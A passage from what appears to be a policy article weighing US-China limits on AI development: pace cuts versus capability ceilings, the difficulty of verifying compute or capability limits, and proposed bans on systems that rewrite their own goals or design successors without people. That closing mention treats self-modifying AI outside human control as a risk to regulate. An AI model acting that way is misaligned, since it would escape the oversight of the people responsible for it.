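But the lag argument is stronger against some limits than others. If both countries cut their speed by half, a gap of seven months' progress would stay the same size, and Chinese developers would take 14 months to reach today's American level. Chinese critics fear this outcome when they accuse the Americans of trying to lock in their lead. A fixed ceiling at the level of the best American models would instead stop the leaders while Chinese developers caught up. By his own argument, Xu should object much less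 to a ceiling than to a slower pace, although Washington would object much more to a ceiling.

Either kind of limit would be hard to verify. To enforce a compute limit, inspectors would have to track chips in both countries and in the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent capacity. The new American licences may give Washington some view of those data centres, but China has no comparable view of American ones. A fixed compute limit would also allow more capable models every year as training methods improved. A capability limit would avoid that problem, but somebody would have to test unreleased models, and it is hard to imagine OpenAI or Moonshot admitting inspectors from the other's country.

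A ban on specific kinds of system may have a better chance. At the Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen accepted restrictions on systems that might rewrite their own goals, and Xi's insistence on human control could support a rule against AI that designs its successors without people involved. Such a rule would constrain Chinese companies as well as American ones, since Z.ai has made self-improving AI one of its goals.
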